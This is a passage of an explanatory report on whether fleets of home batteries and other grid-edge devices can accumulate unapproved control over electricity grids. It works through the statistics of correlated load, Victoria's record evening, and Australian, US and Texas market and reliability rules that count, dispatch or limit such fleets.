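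Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it isn't negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable and they should have known it. A company whose fleet surged might say that nobody could have known what the program had learned. But a company that rewards its software for finding the hours when power is cheap has good reason to expect that its rivals' software will find the same hours.

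## When small decisions add up: the arithmetic of correlated devices

If rival companies' software increasingly picks the same hours, the grid loses some of the protection it gets from households using power at different times. People who think home devices stay within bounds expect most of the changes in their use to cancel out across hundreds of thousands of homes, while people who think control builds up without approval expect the changes to add up. A standard statistical formula shows that a surprisingly low correlation between devices is enough for the changes to add up more than they cancel out.

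### How the total varies

Suppose that a fleet has N devices and that the power each one draws varies from moment to moment. The typical distance between the fleet's total and its average is:

SD = σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

SD is the standard deviation of the total, the usual measure of spread. N is the number of devices, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a single device. The correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if the devices act independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The formula assumes that all devices vary equally and all pairs are equally correlated, so for a real fleet ρ is roughly the average correlation across all pairs.

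The first term under the square root, N, comes from each device's own variation. The second, N(N − 1)ρ, comes from any tendency of devices to vary together, and N(N − 1) is the number of pairs counted in both directions. With 600,000 devices, the first term is 600,000 and the second is about 360 billion times ρ.

Suppose 600,000 batteries, about the number in Australian homes in June 2026, all share one grid. Each is equally likely to be idle or drawing 5 kilowatts. A battery then draws 2.5 kilowatts on average and is always 2.5 kilowatts above or below that, so σ is 2.5 kilowatts. The fleet draws 1,500 MW on average, and its total could range from zero to 3,000 MW.

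| Correlation (ρ) | How often two batteries do the same thing | Share of the fleet that would have to follow one common signal | Spread of the total (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time | None | 1.9 MW |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 10% | 150 MW |
| 0.1 | 55% | 32% | 474 MW |
| 1 | Always | All | 1,500 MW |

If the batteries are independent, their total load hardly varies, and an operator could treat the fleet as a constant load of 1,500 MW. At a correlation of 0.01, two batteries match only slightly more often than two tossed coins would, and nobody watching the pair would notice. But the spread in the fleet's total load is 77 times larger than with independent batteries.

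The two terms are equal when ρ is about 0.0000017, or one divided by the number of other batteries. Well above that level, a bigger fleet no longer gives a smoother total. Doubling the fleet to 1.2 million batteries would raise the spread from 1.9 to only 2.7 MW if they were independent, but from 150 to 300 MW at a correlation of 0.01. At that correlation, households' differing habits keep the spread at a tenth of its maximum but don't make the changes cancel out.

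### Where the correlation comes from

A correlation of 0.01 would arise if one battery in ten followed a common signal and the rest acted independently. Those 60,000 batteries would switch 300 MW on or off together, while the other 540,000 would add almost nothing to the spread.

The common signal could be a sunny midday, a retailer's free hours, a company's schedule or identical settings in the inverters. It could also be the rebound after a restriction ends, as with New Zealand's water heaters. The formula gives the same spread for all of these, so a high correlation is not evidence that anyone is in control.

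About 10% of Australian households with batteries have connected them to a virtual power plant (VPP), according to RenewEconomy's *Passive home batteries deliver “enormous benefits” to the grid, says AEMO* (2026). If one company ran all of those batteries, it could produce the 300 MW swing whenever it chose. Several companies share the Australian VPP market, so any one of them could cause only a smaller swing today.

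A scheduler can also keep the total steadier than random charging would. If its software always keeps exactly half of the batteries charging and rotates which ones, the total does not vary.

### The largest loss that Australia prepares for

These figures can be compared with the reserve that operators already hold against sudden changes. In Australia, the fast-acting part of this reserve is called contingency FCAS (frequency control ancillary services). *Improving contingency FCAS arrangements* (2026), a decision by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, explains that the amount depends mainly on the largest credible contingency. This is the biggest sudden loss that AEMO thinks it has to prepare for, such as the failure of a generating unit or a transmission line.

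AEMO recalculates the figure for every five-minute dispatch interval. For generators, it uses the highest output of any single unit at the start of the interval, according to *Contingency FCAS Rule change proposals* (2026), a presentation for the commission by the consultancy ACIL Allen. The country's largest unit is the 750 MW coal plant described in CS Energy's *Kogan Creek Power Station*. A link between two states can carry more. AEMO reports in *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in Automated Procedures Expedited Consultation* (2026) that recent flows on two of these links regularly passed 800 MW, and that a link can become a region's largest contingency while another line is out of service.

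Losing Kogan Creek would remove 750 MW of supply. The illustrative fleet's standard deviation is negligible by comparison if the batteries are independent, but it is a fifth of that loss at a correlation of 0.01 and nearly two thirds at 0.1. It equals the loss at a correlation of 0.25, which would arise if half of the batteries followed one signal. Standard deviation measures typical variation, so rarer swings would be larger. If half of the fleet went from idle to charging at the same moment, demand would rise by 1,500 MW, twice what Kogan Creek can produce.

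The comparison with a failed power station is fair for size but not for speed. The station stops at once, whereas batteries that follow solar output change their charging over hours, and AEMO can adjust dispatch every five minutes. A fleet resembles a failed station only if its devices switch within seconds of one another, as they might after a faulty instruction or the moment a cheap tariff starts.

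ACIL Allen also found that smaller errors already occur in Australia's reserve. Because AEMO uses each unit's output at the start of the interval, it sometimes buys too little reserve to cover what the unit is producing five minutes later. A margin of roughly 30 to 50 MW would very probably cover these shortfalls. They usually haven't endangered the grid, because generators that AEMO has not engaged for the service also respond to changes in frequency. In the example, a correlation of 0.001 would give a spread of 47 MW, so the Australian grid appears to absorb errors of that size.

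The consultants expect other single points of failure to replace coal units as the largest contingency. They list big batteries, gas turbines that share a connection, undersea cables, and lines that serve whole zones of wind and solar farms. They do not list home batteries, which share no single connection.

AEMC notes that AEMO sometimes combines several generators into one contingency. AEMO could, in principle, treat a fleet that depends on one company's servers in the same way, because a single fault could switch all of it. It would first need to know how much power each company can switch and how quickly.

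### A large shift is not always a surprise

The formula describes how much a total varies, but an operator can predict some of that variation. If 100,000 batteries start charging at 11 a.m. every day, their behaviour is almost perfectly correlated and demand rises by 500 MW. An operator that expects the rise can arrange 500 MW of extra supply in advance and needs no reserve for forecast error.

The formula can also be applied to forecast errors, with σ and ρ describing the differences between what each battery does and what the operator expected. Batteries that charge on every sunny day behave in a highly correlated way, but their errors may be small. The errors become correlated when something unexpected affects many batteries at once, such as an unforecast bank of cloud, a retailer's new offer or a bad software update.

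A forecast reduces the error in megawatts by a smaller percentage than it reduces the variance, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the fleet's standard deviation is 474 MW and a forecast accounts for 90% of the variance, the remaining 10% still leaves an error of about 150 MW, almost a third of the original. To bring the error down to 47 MW, the forecast would have to account for 99% of the variance.

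Prices complicate forecasting further. If AEMO publishes a forecast of very high prices for six o'clock, 100,000 batteries might each supply 5 kW then, cutting the demand left for power stations by 500 MW. If the demand forecast ignores this response, AEMO will plan for 500 MW too much generation. If it assumes a response and owners have already used their batteries, AEMO will plan for too little. The response may also change the price that prompted it.

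A shift in demand can cause problems even when the operator expects it. Power stations that increase their output steadily over five minutes can't keep up with a fleet of devices that starts in one second. The local wires also have to be able to carry the extra power.

The AEMC Reliability Panel (2026), which monitors whether Australia has enough supply, explains that reserves cover sudden increases in demand as well as failures of power stations and lines. It warns that even small variations can threaten supply when demand peaks. A 150 MW error that might be harmless on a mild afternoon could therefore be serious on a very hot evening.

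### Victoria's record evening

On 27 January 2026, correlated batteries helped the grid. Demand in Victoria reached 10,736 MW in the half hour to 6 p.m., breaking the record of 10,576 MW set in January 2009, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026). Most home batteries were passive, but they had all charged in the same sunshine, and their owners all needed power on the same hot evening. If the batteries had discharged at random times, they would have reduced the peak less.

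The best-known figure from that day is that each home with a battery drew 1.4 kilowatts less from the grid. AEMO's chief executive, Daniel Westerman, said this applied at the moment of the record, but the quarterly report gives it as an average over the evening peak, from 4 to 9 p.m. AEMO calculated it from two samples of 1,000 homes with solar panels, one with batteries and one without.

The batteries clearly helped, but they probably don't account for the whole 1.4 kilowatt gap between the two groups. The homes with batteries also had more solar capacity, an average of 9.57 kilowatts compared with 5.66 kilowatts for the others, which probably explains some of the gap in the early evening while the sun is still up. People who buy batteries may also use electricity differently from their neighbours.

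AEMO does not give a total for Victoria, but its figures allow a rough estimate. By the end of March, Australia's main grid had about 251,000 approved battery installations under a federal subsidy that began in July 2025, and Victoria had 21% of their storage capacity. That suggests about 53,000 Victorian batteries. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have reduced demand by about 74 MW, less than 1% of the record. This count includes some batteries that were not yet running in January and leaves out older ones. Even if the true reduction was twice as large, it would have been about equal to the 160 MW by which demand broke the old record.

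In New South Wales, AEMO found that homes with batteries drew about 0.9 kilowatts less during the evening peak than homes with solar panels alone, averaged over the first three months of 2026. RenewEconomy applied a similar figure to all 600,000 Australian homes with batteries and estimated a national reduction of nearly 600 MW. This is probably too high for those months, since households were still installing many of the batteries, and larger solar panels also distort the New South Wales comparison. But even half that reduction would match the output of a medium-sized power station, with no central scheduler directing the batteries.

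The batteries also increased demand in the middle of the morning, when the grid usually has more power to spare than in the evening. AEMO found that homes with batteries drew more from the grid in the morning and started exporting solar power later, because the batteries were charging.

The evening is evidence that small decisions can add up without anyone controlling the total. It is also evidence against the idea that correlation is dangerous in itself, because the batteries acted together at the hour when the grid most needed help.

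### How well the operator forecasts home devices

Westerman told the conference that a year earlier AEMO would not have predicted such an effect from passive batteries. That was a failure of long-term planning, which is different from operators being surprised in the control room. A short-term forecaster can learn from last week's demand that homes with batteries draw less in the evening, even if nobody foresaw this when planning new power stations.

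AEMO now tracks the accuracy of its short-term forecasts as price-responsive devices become more common. Its *Unscheduled price responsive resources monitoring and reporting* presents the results in a quarterly dashboard, along with the number of batteries and solar panels. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines* (2025) describe the method, which compares forecasts with actual demand in each region, both across the whole quarter and in at least three periods: the evening peak from 5.30 to 7.30 p.m., the midday low from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., and the night from 1 to 5 a.m.

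The guidelines provide for two main measures of forecast error. Mean bias error averages the errors with their signs, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Root mean square error shows the typical size of the errors. If a forecast is 100 MW too high one evening and 100 MW too low the next, the mean bias error is zero and the root mean square error is 100 MW. If AEMO had not allowed for some home batteries, their effect would probably appear first as bias, because evening forecasts would regularly be too high.

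AEMO also calculates forecast errors for both operational and underlying demand. Operational demand is what large power stations and batteries have to supply. Underlying demand adds back an estimate of what small solar panels produced, based on readings from relatively few of them. If forecasts of operational demand are poor but those of underlying demand are good, small solar panels probably caused the error.

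There is no similar adjustment for home batteries or car charging. If a forecast for six o'clock is 200 MW too high, batteries may have discharged more than expected, or a sea breeze may have let people turn off their air conditioners. The quarterly measures can show that forecasts are getting worse but can't separate these causes. AEMO must also report each year on how much such devices contribute to the errors, as far as it can identify that, and how much they add to the cost of reserve. The size of their contribution remains unclear, so there is much stronger evidence that home batteries shift demand than that they surprise the operator.

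In *Price Responsive Reporting*, AEMO expects demand to become harder to forecast as more of these devices act outside dispatch. Home battery capacity rose by 41% in the June quarter of 2026, according to AEMO's *How Australia's energy markets are evolving*. A forecast based on last summer's demand will therefore reflect far fewer batteries than will be in use next summer. If forecasts become less accurate, the operator may look for more data or better methods, and in extreme cases it may call for changes to the market's design.

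### Why local wires are more exposed

Demand from independent devices evens out much less on a street than across a country. Ten of the batteries in the illustration would draw 25 kilowatts on average. If they were independent, their spread would be about 8 kilowatts, or a third of the average, compared with about 0.1% for the national fleet. If they all followed one signal, their total would be either zero or 50 kilowatts. A local transformer can therefore be overloaded while the national total looks steady.

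Navidi, El Gamal and Rajagopal (2023), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources for Reliability can Significantly Reduce Future Distribution Grid*, simulated how this might develop in the United States. They made their projection before most of Australia's home batteries were installed. They modelled 11 local networks, eight of them in California, at five-year intervals from 2020 to 2050. Each simulation covered a year in 15-minute steps and included solar panels, batteries, car chargers and flexible heating and cooling.

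The researchers compared two ways of controlling the devices. Under local control, each home minimised its own electricity bill. Under centralised control, a single program scheduled every device to avoid overloading transformers and pushing voltages outside their limits, while also taking cost into account. By 2050, local control overloaded an average of 81% of transformers, compared with 28% under centralised control. Voltage problems affected 28% of points on the network under local control and 18% under centralised control.

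Under local control, homes moved car charging and heating out of the expensive hours, much of it to just before or after them, which created sharp new peaks in demand. Making heating and cooling flexible lowered bills by 1.9% but slightly increased the number of overloaded transformers. In a version with 19-kilowatt car chargers, cars under local control charged at an average of 18.5 kilowatts, while the central program spread the same charging over more hours, at an average of 6.8 kilowatts.

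Several assumptions widen the gap between the two results. The central program was given all demand, solar output and car charging times two days in advance. Navidi and colleagues say that such a program could not be built and that it only marks the best possible result. The local controllers all followed the same simple rules under one company's set of tariffs, so they acted more alike than a real mixture of brands and suppliers would. The researchers also assumed high adoption of electric cars, solar panels, batteries and flexible heating.

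Demand growth also explains part of the damage. Under local control, peak demand in 2050 was 50% higher than in 2020. Where a network's data lacked transformer ratings, the researchers set them at 120% of the 2018 peak, so many transformers would have been too small by 2050 in any case. This is consistent with the overloads that remained even with perfect foresight.

The results are consistent with what happened in Victoria. In the simulation, batteries under local control also discharged during the expensive hours, and the new peaks came mainly from cars and heating. RenewEconomy quotes Westerman as saying that the effects of electric cars on Australia's grid have yet to be fully felt. Victoria's record evening is therefore good evidence about home batteries but little evidence about streets where most households also charge a car.

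Navidi and colleagues conclude that local network companies would need to have a key role in coordinating the devices, because whoever coordinates them has to know the limits of the wires. They criticise existing VPPs for trying to cut costs at peak times without considering those limits, so more central control would not be enough unless it also served the local network. Centralised control raised the energy part of customers' bills by about 5%, and the study leaves open whether savings on new transformers would offset the increase.

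## Whether market rules reach the devices: Australia and North America

The case that home devices stay within bounds relies first on market rules. These rules can count a fleet of devices, permit it to sell power, help the system operator forecast it, or limit what it does. The first three do not restrict how large the fleet grows or how quickly it moves. The rules also have to apply to the fleets that matter, and a company that sells nothing to the operator may never come under them.

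### Australia's invitation to join dispatch

In Australia, AEMC made a rule for these devices on 19 December 2024. It covers price-responsive resources, meaning devices or groups of devices that change their use or output when prices change. AEMC (2026) describes three parts: a way for fleets to join dispatch, payments for those that join, and monitoring of those that don't.

The first part, called dispatch mode, opens in May 2027. Suppose a retailer controls 10,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each. It could offer AEMO 30 megawatts whenever the wholesale price reaches A$200 per megawatt-hour. Every five minutes, AEMO would compare that offer with those from power stations. If the price reached that level, AEMO would instruct the fleet to supply 30 megawatts, and the retailer's software would divide the output among the homes. Outside dispatch mode, the retailer can discharge the same batteries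 at the same price without telling AEMO, which has to guess what they will do.

Joining dispatch is voluntary, and the retailer has little to gain from it. When the wholesale price is A$300, a retailer can already avoid buying power at that price by running its customers' homes on their batteries. Joining would bring roughly the same benefit and require the retailer to submit bids and follow instructions. It would also let the fleet sell the service that corrects small errors in frequency, but that may not earn enough to persuade many companies.

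AEMC therefore added A$50 million in payments for early participants, available from April 2026. Other companies in the market pay for this, and the total cannot exceed the benefits AEMC expects. From its modelling, AEMC estimates those benefits at A$834 million between 2027 and 2050, or about A$35 million a year, if the resources take part.

Dispatch mode can only include batteries that a company controls. About one in ten Australian households with a battery belongs to a VPP, so even if every VPP joined now, roughly nine in ten home batteries would remain outside dispatch mode. That share should fall if VPPs grow as AEMO expects.

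### What a volunteer would have to obey

In February 2026, AEMO asked for five amendments to the rule. AEMC considered them uncontroversial and proposed an eight-week process with one round of consultation. Most of the amendments concern drafting and payment dates, but some affect how firmly AEMO can direct a fleet that has joined.

Under the 2024 text, AEMO can cap the output of a volunteer that does not follow its instructions, but cannot require it to produce or consume a particular amount. AEMO asked for the power to set exact targets, as it can for power stations. AEMC then asked companies whether a fleet could meet such a target. A retailer may find that hard, because the batteries could be half empty or their owners could be using them.

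The 2024 text also left volunteers out of the definition of the minimum ramp rate, which sets how fast a resource must be able to change its output when AEMO asks. AEMO wanted to include them. A minimum only stops fleets from being too slow, so it doesn't address the worry that home batteries change their output too fast. Dispatch does address it for fleets that join, because AEMO's instructions set how much they should change their output in each five-minute interval.

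A company can also temporarily withdraw its fleet from dispatch, so AEMO can direct a volunteer only as long as the company wants to take part. AEMO asked AEMC to make clear that a withdrawn fleet may continue to sell contingency reserve.

### Watching the fleets that stay outside

For everyone else, the rule requires monitoring. AEMO already tracks whether price-responsive devices are making its forecasts less accurate. The Australian Energy Regulator's first annual report under the rule is due by 31 December 2026, before dispatch mode opens, so it could provide a baseline for judging whether the new arrangement helps.

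If few companies volunteer and forecasts get worse, the obvious fallback is to make visibility compulsory. A company that controls a fleet would have to send AEMO its schedule but could still decide what the fleet did. This would require less of companies than dispatch does, and would suit a retailer whose software already schedules charging a day ahead.

A compulsory schedule would do little about passive batteries. Their owners have no schedule to send, and each battery's behaviour depends on the weather and on what the household is doing. AEMO would still have to estimate their effect from the number of batteries, the weather forecast and past demand. The schedule would also be of limited use if companies could change it at the last minute without paying anything.

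AEMC's chair, Anna Collyer, compared the reform to giving the electricity system "a pair of glasses". The comparison fits because the rule mainly helps AEMO see fleets. It restrains only fleets that choose to join and sets no maximum fleet size.

### What Order 2222 approves

The main American rule is Order 2222, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued in 2020. It requires the operators of regional wholesale markets to admit groups of small devices. Households bid only through an aggregator. The aggregator combines many devices into a block of at least 100 kilowatts, which twenty home batteries could supply, and shares the payment with their owners, as Joule Post's *FERC Order 2222 Opens Wholesale Markets to Home Solar and Batteries* (2026) explains.

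To enter the market, the aggregator registers the group of devices with the market operator and shows how it will measure what they deliver. The local utility reviews the list of devices, partly to check that its wires can handle them and that nobody is paying for the same service twice.

Each market operator has had to write its own rules and software to implement the order, which has taken years. ISO New England opened registration on 1 November 2026. PJM plans to implement the order in 2028, according to *RTO/ISO Order 2222 Implementation* (2026). In much of the country, aggregators have therefore built fleets before they could enter the market this way.

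Order 2222 mainly requires market operators to let aggregators into their markets. Aggregators do not have to apply, and the order does not limit how much power one of them may control. FERC was trying to remove barriers that kept small devices out of the market, so it had no reason to address companies that chose to stay out.

Changing how California's grid operator accounts for home batteries and similar devices could bring more than 2 GW into its wholesale market, according to an advocate cited in *California DER wholesale market participation could grow 2+ GW* (Martucci, 2026). If so, much of that capacity probably exists already and operates under other arrangements.

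### One fleet's route through the Texas pilot

Order 2222 does not cover the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority over wholesale markets. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has run its own pilot since August 2023. The pilot comes closer than any other scheme covered here to an explicit grant of control, because its rules specify how much power the enrolled fleets may offer.

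The largest participant is Base Power, an Austin company that installs and owns batteries in customers' homes and sells the households electricity. *What’s happening in Texas can help solve the capacity crunch*, by Base's head of markets, Dowling, gives the company's own account of how its batteries enter the pilot.

Base first gets the local network company's agreement to connect each battery. It then lists every device it wants to enrol, with its power, storage capacity and meter number. Under the rules in *Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource (ADER) Pilot Project* (Collins, 2026), the network company has ten working days to respond, or up to 45 days if it needs longer. It can reject homes because of safety, reliability or a conflict with another regulation. It can also decline to take part in the pilot.

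ERCOT then checks the list and can refuse it if the new batteries would exceed the pilot's limits. Base must also register with the state's utility commission and report changes in the enrolled homes, according to ERCOT's *Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource (ADER) Pilot Project*. Finally, ERCOT sends test instructions to the fleet. Dowling says the process takes about 60 days from installation.

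Once a fleet is running, ERCOT sends it an instruction every five minutes, and Base reports the fleet's total power every two seconds. ERCOT checks these reports against readings from household meters or recorders on the batteries. For a fleet above 1 MW, the figures generally have to agree within 10%.

A battery's own readings reach ERCOT immediately, but the aggregator supplies them. Readings from the independent household meter arrive later and combine the battery with everything else in the house. Base wants ERCOT to accept certified meters inside the batteries for both control and payment, subject to audits.

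Dowling reports three hours of results from Base's Houston fleet on 22 July 2026. Following ERCOT's instructions, the fleet went from supplying about 46 MW to drawing about 33 MW within half an hour. It stayed within the permitted error in all 36 five-minute intervals. It missed its target by 1.6 MW on average and by 5.5 MW at worst, usually when the instruction changed sharply. These results show that an operator can direct thousands of home batteries about as closely as it needs to, but the company chose the three hours, and they can't establish how reliable the fleet is over a year.

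ERCOT acknowledges in *ADER Pilot Phase 4* (2026) that its current system does not show how much energy the batteries hold. ERCOT therefore cannot tell from the system whether a fleet supplying 46 MW at 10 p.m. could continue for two hours or only twenty minutes. It can ask the company for the charge levels but does not receive them automatically.

### A limit that moves as the fleets grow

When the pilot began, ERCOT capped fleets at 80 MW in total and reserve at 40 MW, according to slides by Maggio. For a long time, companies did not reach those limits. Utility Dive reported that three virtual power plants offered 25.5 MW in February 2025, and experts said the low limits discouraged companies from joining.

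The pilot then grew quickly. ERCOT's *Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource (ADER) Pilot Project* (2025) raised the total from 160 to 200 MW in October 2025, and ERCOT (2026) raised it again to 500 MW in February 2026. By August, the enrolled fleets had reached 249 MW.

ERCOT's staff can raise the limits without a board vote. The rules require a reliability review once fleets pass 80% of a limit, and ERCOT is expected to make room for further growth as fleets approach it. The limit therefore serves more as a prompt for ERCOT to check for problems than as a fixed ceiling. Even at 500 MW, the fleets would equal only about 0.5% of Texas's record demand of 91 GW, set this year.

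ERCOT raised the overall limit but kept the limits on reserve at 100 MW for each of two services. By August, fleets had filled the limit for the faster service, so companies could not sell more of it.

A separate rule restricts each company's share. Until February 2026, one company could register at most half of the system-wide total, or 100 MW out of 200. The new limit is 90%, or 450 MW out of 500, which would allow one company to control nearly all of the enrolled capacity. Base had enrolled about 29 MW when the old limit ended and had roughly 100 MW approved by August. Dowling calculates that Base holds 71% of the pilot, using a total of 145 MW, but ERCOT's total of 249 MW would make its share about 41%.

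In June 2026, ERCOT removed another limit that it had decided it did not need. Until then, the fleets connected at one point in its network model could not offer more power than that point's rating. ERCOT's dispatch software also doesn't enforce limits on the local wires, so Base and the local network company have to allow for those limits when they register the fleet. This partly answers Taft's worry about tier bypassing, because the network company approves the homes beforehand. But ERCOT's instructions then take no account of how heavily loaded the local wires are at the time.

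### The batteries that Base has not enrolled

The pilot's limits apply only to batteries in the pilot. Dowling's monthly figures show how many of Base's batteries are outside it:

| Month | Base's whole fleet | Enrolled in the pilot | Outside the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 34 MW | 7 MW | 27 MW |
| November 2025 | 84 MW | 9 MW | 75 MW |
| May 2026 | 173 MW | 81 MW | 92 MW |
| August 2026 | 206 MW | 81 MW | 125 MW |

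The enrolled share rose from 20% to 47%, then fell to 39%. But the amount outside the pilot grew more than fourfold in fourteen months, even as Base enrolled more batteries. These figures exclude the batteries that Base installs for partner utilities.

Base Power's *ADER progress update* (2026) attributes the gap to the approval process, which it says cannot keep up with installations. That delay explains part of the gap. The fleet in the table was growing by about 17 MW a month in mid-2026, so a 60-day process would leave about 34 MW waiting, and Base did have 30 MW pending in August. The delay doesn't explain the other 90 MW, roughly. Base may be saving up its applications, since ERCOT adds new batteries only when it updates its network model, or some homes may be in areas whose network company does not take part.

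Base owns all of these batteries, so it can presumably run the ones outside the pilot on its own schedule. The pilot's rules don't restrict how it does so. This is the situation the accumulation argument is about, although 125 MW is small for a grid the size of Texas's. Base says it wants to enrol more.

The 500 MW limit restricts how much home capacity ERCOT can direct, not how much the companies control. If enrolled fleets reached the limit, companies could keep installing batteries, but ERCOT would have no authority to dispatch the new ones. Raising the limit may therefore bring more batteries under ERCOT's instructions.

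Small generators and batteries on local networks across the Texas grid had a capacity of 7,230 MW at the end of 2025, according to Henry's *DERs in the ERCOT Interconnection*. The pilot's 249 MW is about 3% of that. This share makes the pilot look smaller than it is, because the total includes both larger local plants that can enter the market under other rules and many solar panels, which cannot produce more on request.

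### Where the batteries are

ERCOT has proposed a fourth phase of the pilot and planned a board vote on it for December 2026. ERCOT now dispatches a fleet as if the batteries were spread evenly over a large zone. Under the proposal, all of one company's homes with batteries served by the same substation transformer would form a separate resource. ERCOT would then receive the batteries' charge levels and could take account of their location.

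How much a battery can relieve an overloaded line depends heavily on its location. In an example with invented figures, Dowling calculates that 40 MW of batteries in the right place would relieve a line as much as about 490 MW spread across the zone. By the same arithmetic, if those 40 MW of batteries charged at the wrong moment, they could overload the line as much as a far larger fleet spread across Texas.

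Several companies could have resources below one transformer, and ERCOT would dispatch each of them independently. ERCOT's model stops at the transformer and does not include the individual lines that lead from there to the streets. The proposal would help with congestion on the main grid but leave the network companies to handle conflicts on the smaller local lines.

ERCOT also wants to replace the pilot with permanent rules. In April 2026, *ADER Transition from Pilot to Protocols* (El-Madhoun, 2026) targeted the fourth quarter for a full proposal and noted that the fleets had grown more than expected under the pilot. Companies and ERCOT still exchange lists of homes by spreadsheet and email. ERCOT was still working out how to set limits under the permanent rules, so the limits may be looser or tighter than the pilot's.

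### Reliability standards that count plants

Market rules govern who may sell power. Separate rules cover reliability, and they apply in Texas too. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves those that apply in the United States. Most of the duties fall on companies that must register with NERC.

Many solar farms, wind farms and large batteries connect to the grid through inverters, the electronic units that also connect home batteries. FERC (2026) explains that the owner of such a plant must register if the plant has a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), about 20 MW, and connects at 60 kilovolts or more.

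NERC adds small units together to reach this threshold if they feed one connection point through wires designed mainly to carry their power. A solar farm may have hundreds of inverters, each far below 20 MVA, and NERC counts their combined capacity if they are connected this way. Four thousand home batteries of 5 kilowatts could also supply 20 MW, but they connect at low voltage through wires designed to supply homes, so NERC doesn't add them together. Their owners don't have to register, even if the same software controls all the batteries. The same would be true for 400,000 such batteries, with a combined capacity of 2,000 MW.

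This clearly supports the claim that approval by size misses the total. NERC has a practical reason to go by size, because it could hardly supervise every household with a battery. But it could register the aggregator, a single company with a known fleet. NERC published a paper on aggregators in 2022, and its working group on small devices has produced twelve white papers and six guidelines, according to Henry. In June 2026, NERC's technical committee approved the latest update to a guideline that advises aggregators and grid operators on a standard for inverters on local networks. Guidelines are not binding, so none of this has made registration compulsory for aggregators.

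### New standards for data

FERC also ordered NERC in 2023 to write new standards for inverters, including small ones on local networks that together have a material effect on the main grid. In February 2026 FERC approved a set of these standards, mainly covering data and computer models. They are final, but each takes effect on the schedule in its own implementation plan.

Under the new standards, grid planners specify the data they need to model the system. Local utilities registered with NERC, along with other grid companies, must provide data about inverters on local networks. Planners can represent thousands of these inverters as one combined model. At least once every 24 months, they must compare their models of the grid with how it actually behaved. If home batteries responded to a fault differently from the model, this comparison might reveal it.

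The standards cover only some of the devices at the grid edge. Their definition includes generators and storage that can supply power from a local network, so a home battery counts, and a car that can feed power back to the grid probably does too. FERC noted that the definition leaves out demand response, which planners usually include in their demand forecasts. A fleet of thermostats or ordinary car chargers would therefore not count as a distributed resource, even though it can change demand by hundreds of megawatts.

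Aggregators have no reporting duty as such. FERC's estimate of the work the main data standard will create covers 299 local utilities and 1,834 owners of generators, among others, but lists no aggregators. A utility can report the number and type of batteries it has connected, but it may not know that one company's software schedules half of them. A planner would need to know that to judge whether the batteries will act together.

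The standards are still useful because they require American planners to consider the total, and the accumulation argument depends on nobody doing so. But modeling the total doesn't give anyone permission to control it, and a planner who finds that a fleet has become dangerously large cannot use these standards to shrink it.

### Permitting, counting, forecasting and limiting

| Rule | Permits | Counts | Helps with forecasts | Limits |
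|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's dispatch mode | Fleets that volunteer | Fleets that volunteer | Yes, from May 2027 | Sets targets for fleets while they take part |
| Australia's monitoring | No | Estimates the effect of fleets outside dispatch | Measures how far forecasts miss | No |
| Order 2222 | Fleets that apply | Fleets that apply | Yes, where a market dispatches them | No overall limit |
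| Texas pilot | Fleets that apply | Every enrolled battery | Yes, though ERCOT can't yet see charge levels | 500 MW in total and 100 MW for each reserve service |
| NERC registration | No | Plants of at least 20 MVA at 60 kV or more | No | No limit on home devices |
| Data standards of 2026 | No | Generators and batteries on local networks | Improves planning models | No |

Texas is the only place in the table with a limit on a total, and a company can avoid it by leaving its batteries out of the pilot. An operator gets real authority over a fleet only if the company decides to join. The rules that apply without the company's agreement count or model the devices but don't change how they behave.

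This fits the view that regulators grant control piece by piece, since an enrolled fleet in Texas has an approval that states where it operates and how much it may offer. It is weaker evidence that market rules constrain all home devices. That evidence would be stronger if most fleets chose to join, which would depend largely on whether dispatch paid better than staying outside.

### Whether costs discipline the fleets outside dispatch

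Supporters of market rules can reply that a company loses money if it runs its fleet badly, even if it hasn't registered the fleet with the operator for dispatch. In Australia and Texas, a retailer has to cover the wholesale cost of the power its customers use. In Britain, a supplier buys power in advance for each half hour and pays an imbalance charge on any difference between what it bought and what its customers used.

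The incentive can be large. If 10,000 batteries charge at 5 kilowatts for an hour, they use 50 megawatt-hours. This costs their retailer A$2,500 at a wholesale price of A$50 per megawatt-hour, and A$50,000 at A$1,000. High prices usually mean that power is scarce, so the retailer has good reason to keep its fleet from charging when the grid is under strain. Base has the same incentive for the batteries it has not enrolled, because it also sells those households their electricity.

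This discipline probably explains much of why fleets behave well on ordinary days. It works less well for sudden changes in power, because meters record energy over intervals of several minutes (15 for Texas household meters). Suppose a 50 MW fleet charges at full power for the first half of an interval and discharges at full power for the second half. The meters record almost no net use, so the retailer pays almost nothing, but the grid has to absorb a swing of 100 MW. In the pilot, ERCOT's two-second readings would show the swing.

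Exposure to costs can also make companies act together, because it pushes them all towards the same cheap hours, and it doesn't slow them down. The Dutch operator's proposed limit for large generating units suggests that paying companies to help balance the grid had brought a useful response, but one too fast for the operator.

The company that pays is not always the one that controls the devices. If a manufacturer's servers schedule batteries around a household tariff, the household pays the tariff and its retailer bears any difference between the tariff and the wholesale price. A poor schedule may cost the manufacturer nothing. The retailer cannot order the manufacturer to change its software, and changing the tariff takes time.

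Australia's frequency performance payments target the harm more directly by rewarding resources that help steady the grid's frequency and charging those that disturb it. The 2024 rule required AEMO to prepare to apply these payments to volunteers in dispatch mode by 1 June 2026. AEMO then found that the cost and complexity might outweigh the benefits, and asked to postpone the change while AEMC considers whether the payments should apply to such fleets.

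## Whether device limits hold: inverter settings and remote updates

Where market rules don't restrain a fleet, people who think home devices stay within bounds rely on the devices' technical limits. Some of these limits are physical, but others are settings that an installer or manufacturer can change, sometimes from another continent.

### Physical limits and settings

A home battery's cells and electronics can carry only so much current, which limits its power. The house's main fuse sets a second limit. With a 230-volt supply and a 100-amp fuse, the house can draw about 23 kilowatts, so a battery, a car charger and a heat pump together can't draw much more than that for long.

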